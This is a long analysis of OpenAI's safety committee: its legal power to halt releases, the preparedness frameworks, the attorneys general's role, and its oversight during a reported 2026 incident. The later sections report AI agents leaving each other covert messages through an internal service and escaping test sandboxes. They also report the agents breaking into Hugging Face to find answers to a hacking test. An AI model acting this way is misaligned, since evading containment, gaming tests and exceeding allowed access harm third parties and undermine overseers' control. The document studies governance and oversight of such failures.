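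The Foundation's power over who sits on the Group's board comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation keeps them. The Foundation can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found that the charter also lets the Group's shareholders do so by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

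The other shareholders' power to remove directors is a limited threat to the Foundation. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation still has the 26% it held at the restructuring, the others would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it wanted to keep. They could remove three of the current nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. A director who helped block a release would still have reason to worry about being removed if the decision angered nearly all the investors.

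Because of the Class N shares, the Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its main assets, to amend its governance guidelines or the charter's article on its public benefit, to issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote for directors. It also needs approval for charter or bylaw changes that would particularly harm the Class N holder. These rights protect the Foundation's control of the Group but don't cover model releases. Only the contract gives the committee a direct say over a release.

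### Delay, halt or request

OpenAI, the attorneys general and the committee's own chair have described its power in noticeably different ways.

| Description | Who acts | What they may do | If the model is below the risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | The committee, "along with the full board" | Delay a release until management deals with safety concerns | No provision |
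| California memorandum, October 2025 | The committee | Require safeguards, up to halting the release | The committee may still refuse |
| Kolter, November 2025 | The committee | "Request delays" until certain safeguards are in place | No provision |

The words "along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they can do so only together. If they must act together, the committee cannot stop a release the board wants, and Altman sits on that board. In the memorandum, the committee alone has this authority.

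A delay and a halt differ mainly in who decides when they end. If the committee delays a release "until" management meets some condition, management may declare the condition met, whereas a halt lasts until the committee lifts it. In practice the two may differ little, because paragraph 11 presents even a halt as a safeguard that the committee requires, and the committee will usually have in mind something that would change its decision.

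Kolter's word, "request", is more worrying, because management can turn down a request. He used it again under oath in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had "formally requested" delays. It may just be a director's polite way of describing an instruction. He also testified that there had been no pushback, which is reassuring about relations inside OpenAI but doesn't show whether management could legally have refused.

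The clause on risk thresholds is the memorandum's most useful addition. OpenAI's safety framework sets out which test results call for which safeguards, and management's staff run the tests. The clause lets the committee accept every test result and still refuse a release, either because it thinks the thresholds are too lenient or because it has noticed a danger that the framework doesn't test for. Without it, management could argue that a model that passes should be released, and that the committee's job is only to check that the staff followed the framework.

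### A refusal, step by step

Suppose management reports that a new model falls below the safety framework's threshold for stronger safeguards. Three of the committee's five members think the tests were too easy and vote to halt the release until an outside laboratory repeats them. A competitor has just released a similar model, and management wants to release its own this week.

Management's best argument, that the model passed, fails under paragraph 11. The written consent covers deployment, which includes releasing a model, so management would struggle to argue that the release is not a safety and security matter. The main obstacle to release is the contract. If it gives the committee a true approval right, the Group would breach it by releasing the model without the committee's approval.

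The Group's board might side with management. The mission-only rule would stop its directors from citing revenue or the competitor's market share, but they could still conclude that the mission favors release. Even then, the contract would require the company to obtain consent.

If the Group went ahead regardless, the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract. The committee could not bring the case itself, because it is not a legal person. Unless the written consent lets the committee hire lawyers and sue in the Foundation's name, the decision to sue would fall to the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the Group's board. A court order could still help some days after the release if the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, since OpenAI could switch it off, but it could do almost nothing once OpenAI had published the model's weights for anyone to download.

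The Foundation can also replace the Group's directors, and the new directors could order management to withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing them would take six votes if all eleven Foundation directors voted. The five committee members together would need only one more vote. If only Kolter and Christiano were in favor, they would need four of the nine people who sit on both boards, and those four would be voting to remove their colleagues and perhaps themselves. The threat is therefore more credible when the committee blocks a release unanimously than when it does so by three votes to two.

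Before breaking a contract, management would probably try the quieter option of asking the Foundation's board to overrule the committee. Whether the board can do this directly depends on the unpublished texts. If the contract requires the committee's own consent, the board could not consent in its place, but it could change the committee.

### How the Foundation's board could weaken the committee

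The board that created the committee can rewrite its authority, and the safeguards against this vary a good deal from one text to another.

| What would change | Who would have to agree | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's authority | The Foundation's board | In advance for material changes, with no minimum period |
| The committee's members | The Foundation's board | None specified |
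| The approval contract | The Foundation and the Group | A prompt copy of any material amendment |
| The mission-only rule | The Group, with the Foundation's written approval | At least 21 days if it counts as a change of mission |
| The rights of the Class N shares | The Group, with the Foundation's written approval | At least 21 days if the reduction is material |
| The memorandum | The Foundation and the attorney general | His written consent |

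The memorandum is ambiguous about how much the committee's authority can be changed. The first sentence of paragraph 11 commits OpenAI to the committee's power to halt a release, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without Bonta's consent. The next sentence requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that the Foundation can make some. The natural reading is that the power to halt must stay and that the notice requirement covers changes to the committee's other authority. The Foundation could argue that it may make any change once it has given notice, but that would make the first sentence nearly worthless.

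The attorney general also has fewer rights over a change to the committee than over, for example, a change of control. For transactions that require 21 days' notice, he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and insist on receiving all the material facts before the 21 days begin. Changes to the committee don't require 21 days' notice, so the Foundation could notify him of one on a Friday and make it the following Monday.

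Replacing members is the easiest way around the committee, because it leaves the committee's authority untouched and so doesn't clearly trigger paragraph 11, which entitles Delaware's attorney general to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. That requirement might cover a purge of the committee but probably not the replacement of one member. In the example, a single replacement would turn a three-to-two refusal into a three-to-two approval. Kolter's place as chair was guaranteed only at the time of the restructuring. His successor would have to sit only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano is currently the only other director who does. To install a more accommodating chair, the board would have to appoint a new director or move one off the Group's board.

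All of these directors owe legal duties to the Foundation and its mission. A director who removed a colleague to protect a product launch would breach those duties. A Delaware court might undo such a move, as in the Hollinger case, but probably not if the directors honestly thought the committee was wrong.

### The attorneys general in court

The attorneys general can sue without a vote by anyone at OpenAI. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Separately from the agreements, both offices can act when a charity's directors fail in their duties. Not For Private Gain interprets this to mean that they could intervene if the Foundation kept Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

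Before Attorney General Bonta's office could act, it would have to learn that the committee had refused a release or that management had ignored the refusal. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report either. Senior people from the Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, rather than its Safety and Security Committee, must be available twice a year. In a dispute that lasts a week, press reports might well be the attorney general's best source of information.

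On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group over the July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The claims are based on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance rather than breach of the memorandum. One likely reason is that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to have a committee with the power to require safeguards but doesn't oblige the committee to use that power, so a serious safety failure can happen without anyone breaking paragraph 9 or 11.

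The suit also casts doubt on how much the attorney general has learned from the regular meetings. They are meant to give his office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but his complaint alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

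Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum, but the orders matter more because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. A judge could in principle impose safeguards that the committee never asked for.

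### What the public texts leave open

No public document defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement found the wording of the mission-only rule somewhat reassuring, because it read the rule as counting everything the committee does as a safety and security issue. On that reading, the committee can settle a dispute over its scope by acting. But an approval right is of little use if nobody asks for approval, and management will usually be the first to decide whether the committee needs to see a plan.

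The Group clearly needs approval to release a major new model. It is less clear whether it needs approval to resume testing a model that has escaped from a test environment, or to use a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it. The written consent covers development as well as deployment, which suggests that it does, but paragraph 11 explicitly mentions only halting a release. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum covers AI's risks to teenagers in a separate paragraph that does not mention the committee. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the relevant part of the contract.

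If OpenAI lists on the stock market, the committee could lose its contractual rights, because agreements between private companies and their investors often end when the company lists. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both these rights and the Class N rights will survive a listing, but had received no public answer by September 2026. The memorandum has no exception for a listing, so if the approval right lapsed, the Foundation would have broken its promise to California. New investors may still press for weaker terms. A listing could also make the contract that grants the committee's rights public, because companies that list in the United States have to file their most important contracts with the securities regulator, and this one would probably qualify.

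### Full of holes, or a substantial improvement

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General presented the deal as the result of long negotiations in which his office had won concessions ensuring that safety would come first. Jennings likewise described a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Both had reason to describe their own work favorably, but the committee's powers on paper support their descriptions.

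Critics who spoke to the news site CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) mostly objected to who would hold those powers. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence to work properly. Bell's coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an entirely separate charity. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Such a transfer would have created an independent charity but would not necessarily have given it any say over OpenAI's models.

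Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called the result a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. Under that December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a charity working in areas such as health care and education, with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. The plan included no approval right and no mission-only rule. But the coalition considered the outcome a significant downgrade from OpenAI's previous structure, because the nonprofit used to control the whole business and now has a veto only on safety and security.

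These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each compares the deal with something different. The critics are right that the committee's independence is weakly protected, and the ease of replacing its members is a more serious weakness than any they named. But the attorneys general did obtain a power that OpenAI had not planned to leave with the nonprofit. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. He was hopeful because of the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing reason to step in. Obsolete was more cautious, noting that OpenAI had a string of scandals while the nonprofit still controlled everything.

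## How a release decision reaches OpenAI's committee

The committee can halt a release only if it learns about the model in time and knows enough to object. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes most of the steps between testing a new model and launching it. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest published. Under the framework, company staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. An appendix describes the committee's powers in two sentences.

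### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

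The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to some agents that only its own staff will use, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules apply.

Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best available software tools, to learn how much a capable attacker could get out of it. For each evaluation, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

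If a model crosses a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is understandable in a business, but it slightly encourages the group to recommend release.

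### The chief executive's decision

The group only advises on a release. The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates ("leadership" in the framework) decides whether to release the model and can accept whatever risk remains.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. OpenAI presumably wanted to keep slow reviews from holding up launches, but this power is not limited to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast track. If a member kept recommending against releases, leadership could let the appointment lapse or stop waiting for the group's advice.

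Management can also relax OpenAI's safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework gives the committee no specific part in this decision, although competitive pressure on management would be strongest at that point.

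*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. OpenAI wrote that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, but leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework alone therefore guarantees nothing that leadership does not want, and any guarantee has to come from someone who can overrule leadership.

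### Where the committee comes in

| Step | Who decides | What the committee can do under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and Capabilities Report | Staff run the tests | Demand the report |
| Thresholds and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group, as advice | Demand the group's reasoning |
| Release or no release | Chief executive or a designated person | Review the decision |
| Reversing the decision | "The Board" | Ask the board to act |

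The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the board, so on this wording the committee can investigate a release by itself but needs the full board to stop it.

OpenAI published that wording six months before it told California's attorney general that the committee itself had the authority to halt a release, and it has not reconciled the two. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the framework still describes a company with one board and omits the committee's power to require safeguards. It is also no longer clear which board may reverse a decision, because "the Board" meant the nonprofit's board in April 2025 and the Group now has its own as well.

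This could matter in a dispute over the approval right, because the California memorandum ties that right to the committee's earlier practice. The framework is the most detailed public account of that practice, and the Group's lawyers could cite it as evidence that the committee only reviewed decisions and the board reversed them. The Foundation could best respond by citing paragraph 11 of the memorandum.

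The framework also leaves unclear when the committee reviews a release. The power to "review decisions" suggests that the committee looks at a release after the chief executive has approved it, and the framework doesn't require management to wait for the committee to finish. In practice, the committee seems to review releases before launch, and management has waited for it at least some of the time. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review" and that this had delayed models, according to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain.

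Changes to the framework raise a similar problem. The 2025 version does not include the committee approval that OpenAI promised in September 2024. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The committee may well have approved the April 2025 text, but the written procedure now lets management rewrite the tests the committee relies on without the committee's approval.

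### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks overlap but cover different harms and give the committee different roles.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
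|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers some of them | Covers some of them, for the risk that they get around oversight |
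| Committee's role in releases | May review decisions and demand information | None of its own; points to the other framework for details |
| Committee's role in changes to the document | None stated | Receives material updates "for oversight" |

Unlike the older framework, the newer one therefore lets the committee see material changes to the rules, but it gives the committee no further role in them. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and the Safety Advisory Group and several executives may propose changes, but the committee may not. OpenAI must publish a material update and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it does not have to show the committee the text before adopting it.

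Under the newer framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But on who makes deployment decisions, the framework refers readers back to the appendix under which the chief executive decides. For European purposes, it also gives oversight of these risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU. Neither framework settles whose view would prevail if that board and the committee disagreed about a European launch.

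Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Among other things, the newer document lacks the commitment to halt development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it no longer gives the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The criticism is fair about procedures but not about the harms covered, since the newer document applies to much smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

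According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to follow its Frontier Governance Framework. But the committee's rights to review releases and demand information appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to that document's appendix, but it is unclear whether the reference is enough to bring those rights under SB 53.

### The promised rewrite

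In April 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and expected to update it before any model reached a Critical threshold. It did not publish an update before designating its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023.

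OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement behind that report, described a broader framework that would cover training as well as deployment. In late September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still referred to a framework in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explained how the company handles risk from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI seems not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

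The August announcement did not mention the committee, but it was mainly about engineering, so the omission may mean little. The rewrite is still the obvious chance to add the power that OpenAI has already promised two attorneys general the committee will have. One sentence stating that no covered release may go ahead until the committee approves it would remove most of the ambiguity.

### What the committee sees

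In September 2024, OpenAI promised that, besides briefings from leadership, the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. Representatives of the safety and security teams would also meet the committee regularly. These meetings could be very useful because the committee's other information comes through the executives whose decisions it reviews. Their value depends on who picks the representatives and whether the directors can talk to them without an executive in the room, neither of which the announcement covers.

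An accurate briefing can still omit what the directors most need to know. Suppose OpenAI has decided that a score of 70% on a set of hacking tasks would suggest High capability, and a new model scores 64%. The Safety Advisory Group may reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold, and the committee may hear only that conclusion. The committee can refuse a model that is below the threshold, but that power is of little use unless the directors can question the result. To do that, they would have to know how close the score was, how hard the testers tried and whether better tools would have raised it. OpenAI itself treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a gap of six points may not mean much.

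The committee's right to demand reports helps because there is usually a file to request. OpenAI has committed to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. But if leadership makes a decision without the group, that file may not exist. The directors also need to know about a decision before they can ask for its file.

In one respect, OpenAI's employees have a clearer right to information than the committee does. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The committee can demand far more, but the framework does not require management to send it either document automatically. Employees can report suspected violations under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, but the framework does not require those reports to reach the committee.

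### Part-time members and no known staff

All five committee members are part-time directors. A full-time staff could read the reports for them, compare a summary with the underlying results and notice what the summary left out. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of such a staff. It noted that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and that the known hires work on grants and general operations. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

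At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that the company's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. That may be reading too much into an answer about research staff. A committee can oversee a company without doing its own research, though it does need a few people who understand evaluations and do not work for the executives under review.

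The Foundation should have enough money for committee staff, because the Group has a duty to support it. Staff on loan from the Group would solve the shortage of time but would be only partly independent, because they might expect to return to jobs under the same managers. The Foundation would do better to hire its own staff or pay an outside testing organization that reports directly to the committee. The Safety Advisory Group is already allowed to seek independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives, but it is not required to, and those opinions become part of management's file.

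Kolter and Christiano could do some of this work themselves, but they would have to do it often. OpenAI adopted automated evaluations partly because it was releasing improved models more often, and more frequent releases give directors less time to study each model.

### Training and internal use

OpenAI may train a model for months, and may start using it, before considering it for release. The Preparedness Framework covers part of this period through its rules on internal agents and Critical models. But the briefings OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 concern major releases, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing.

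A late review also makes it harder for the committee to refuse a release. By then, management will have paid for the training run, and researchers may depend on the model for their own work. The committee can still say no, but asking for stronger safeguards before the run began would have been much easier.

Since the attack, OpenAI has added checks at earlier stages. Its monitoring previously did not cover every training run in which models used tools. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It makes sense to leave this job to staff, because a committee of part-time directors could not do it.

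Other early decisions are slow enough for directors to review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra, described a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Later that month, OpenAI argued that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The committee could receive this documentation weeks or months before a release review. However, the safety overview describes no role for the committee in the alignment evaluation. Management can presumably start using a model internally without the committee's consent, unless the unpublished approval contract requires that consent.

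### The dispute over the preparedness team

The committee also depends on whoever writes the risk reports, and OpenAI has reorganized those staff several times. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness Team, testified at the trial that she learned in late 2024 that the company was dissolving the team (reported by Piedmont Exedra). The first version of the Preparedness Framework assigned the technical work to a Preparedness team, which would send regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version does not assign the reports to a named team, so OpenAI can reorganize the work without breaking its own rules.

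In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's article on the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

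OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

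Both sides agree that OpenAI assigned responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams. Much of their disagreement is about whether a team still exists when different people lead its areas. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. That probably overstates the change, because the area leaders report to the same person and the Safety Advisory Group still reviews all the areas.

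The concern behind it is reasonable, though, because some dangers come from a combination of capabilities. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could bypass the company's safeguards and compromise its ability to track every other risk. Specialists could each report accurately on their own subject and miss this. The committee needs to know who now writes the overall assessment. If Jain does, the directors have one clear person to question, but they also depend heavily on one manager's judgement.

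### When directors doubt what they hear

OpenAI's board has doubted information from management before. Natasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified by video at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leadership keeping the board informed. She said the board's concerns about him included lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

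McCauley has an interest in defending her vote, but she was describing what she and her colleagues thought at the time, which she would know. An allegation by Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, needs more caution. Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer is not evidence for the allegation.

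McCauley's board already had full authority over the chief executive and could have demanded any report it wanted. The current committee's right to require information from leadership would not have solved her problem, because the answers would still have come from the people she doubted. A committee in her position would need its own staff, outside testers or private access to the safety teams to check whether a briefing was true.

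## What OpenAI's committee has done with its power

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's use of its power comes from brief court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 12 May 2026, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said there had been no pushback, according to the trial transcript cited by Not For Private Gain.

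Kolter had been less forthcoming in November 2025, when he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever used its power over a release. In the same article, Nathan Calvin said OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general could be "a really big deal" or could "just be the words on paper", and that nobody knew yet which. The testimony is decent evidence that the promises are more than words on paper.

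Kolter was under oath and had good reason not to invent two delays that OpenAI's records could disprove. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and evidence of an active safety committee helped OpenAI's side. The facts he gave are therefore safer to rely on than his description of how smoothly everything went.

Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. The concern could have been one of many, since he had told O'Brien that the committee looks at chatbots' effects on mental health as well as at cyberattacks and bioweapons. "Sort of formally" leaves it unclear whether the committee voted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety staff had already recommended waiting, in which case the committee was only backing them up.

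Before October 2025 the committee had no contractual approval right over OpenAI Group's actions, because the Group did not yet exist in its present form. If both requests came before then, management's cooperation is weak evidence of how it would treat the new right.

Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging and relied on it to grade OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the committee can require safeguards and halt releases. The grade is generous on halting releases, since the only known examples are requests for delay.

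### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing new models in closed environments, most of which were supposed to keep the models off the internet and apart from one another. The models exploited weaknesses in a software service inside these environments to leave each other messages and get online. In July, models taking a test of hacking skill went looking for the answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face using several security flaws, including login details that people had left exposed on the internet.

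Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to consider it. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so the incident is a fair test of its oversight, though a harder one than a product launch.

OpenAI could first have told the committee in late May, when, according to the company, an internal team noticed an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board. If they had not heard about it in six weeks, it is unlikely that a committee of part-time directors had.

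The second came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the service to communicate and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". It makes sense for on-call staff to make such decisions, because a board committee can't meet for every alert. But OpenAI evidently lacked a clear rule for when an alert was serious enough to escalate. No public account suggests that anyone told the committee about this alert.

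The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that an unauthorized user had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

The restart deserved a second opinion more than any other decision in this sequence. OpenAI knew by then that something had taken over one of its internal systems during testing. A restart can wait a day while someone calls the committee's chair, whereas an overnight alert needs a response within minutes. Not For Private Gain did not establish whether the committee had any role in these events or had heard about the earlier failures to contain the models.

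Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network and began stopping the tests. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company, and it told the public the next day.

That announcement seems to be the earliest public evidence that the committee knew anything. In it, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its research infrastructure that would slow research, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their impact. OpenAI had detected the activity only two days earlier, so there cannot have been many briefings about it yet. The wording also suggests that management had already chosen the controls and was keeping the committee informed, and being informed is the weakest power a safety body can have.

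### The committee's part in the investigation

OpenAI soon gave the committee a bigger role, at least in its public statements. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers "and with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Four days later, OpenAI wrote that it would go over the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

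Directors who oversee an investigation can decide which questions it covers, interview staff and object to a draft. If they receive only the finished findings, they mostly have to work with the questions management chose. OpenAI's committee may have done both, but the company has not described any question the committee asked or any change it required.

The technical report of 26 August doesn't settle this. In its closing paragraph, OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", then described the general duties of the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. The company's shorter public account, published the same day, did not mention the committee.

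The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, examined the models' behavior and published their own report. These outside reviews make the technical findings more believable. But OpenAI described the experts as working with the company, and did not mention any arrangement for them to report to the committee.

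The technical report also left out much of what would help in judging the committee. OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That review would cover who knew about the warnings, whom they told and who decided to carry on.

OpenAI admitted that its response had been too slow. In the technical report it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), changed "could" to "should" and added that the incident "should never have occurred". OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The published plan assigns these matters to the company's research, safety and security teams and states no role for the committee. OpenAI could easily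 give it one, for example by requiring that the chair be notified within a day when a model escapes its test environment.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argued that the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in the AI safety laws of California, Illinois and New York, so for now the public depends on what OpenAI discloses voluntarily.

### The Astra slowdown

While investigating the attack, OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in it. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework requires. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).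 There is no public statement about when the committee learned of the delay.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. It estimated that the safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20% on average.

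OpenAI executives explained this decision in public. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters, and Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who thought the pause was a positive sign and a possible guide for how AI companies should handle such concerns. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate and that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He expected how long the effort lasted to depend partly on the market.

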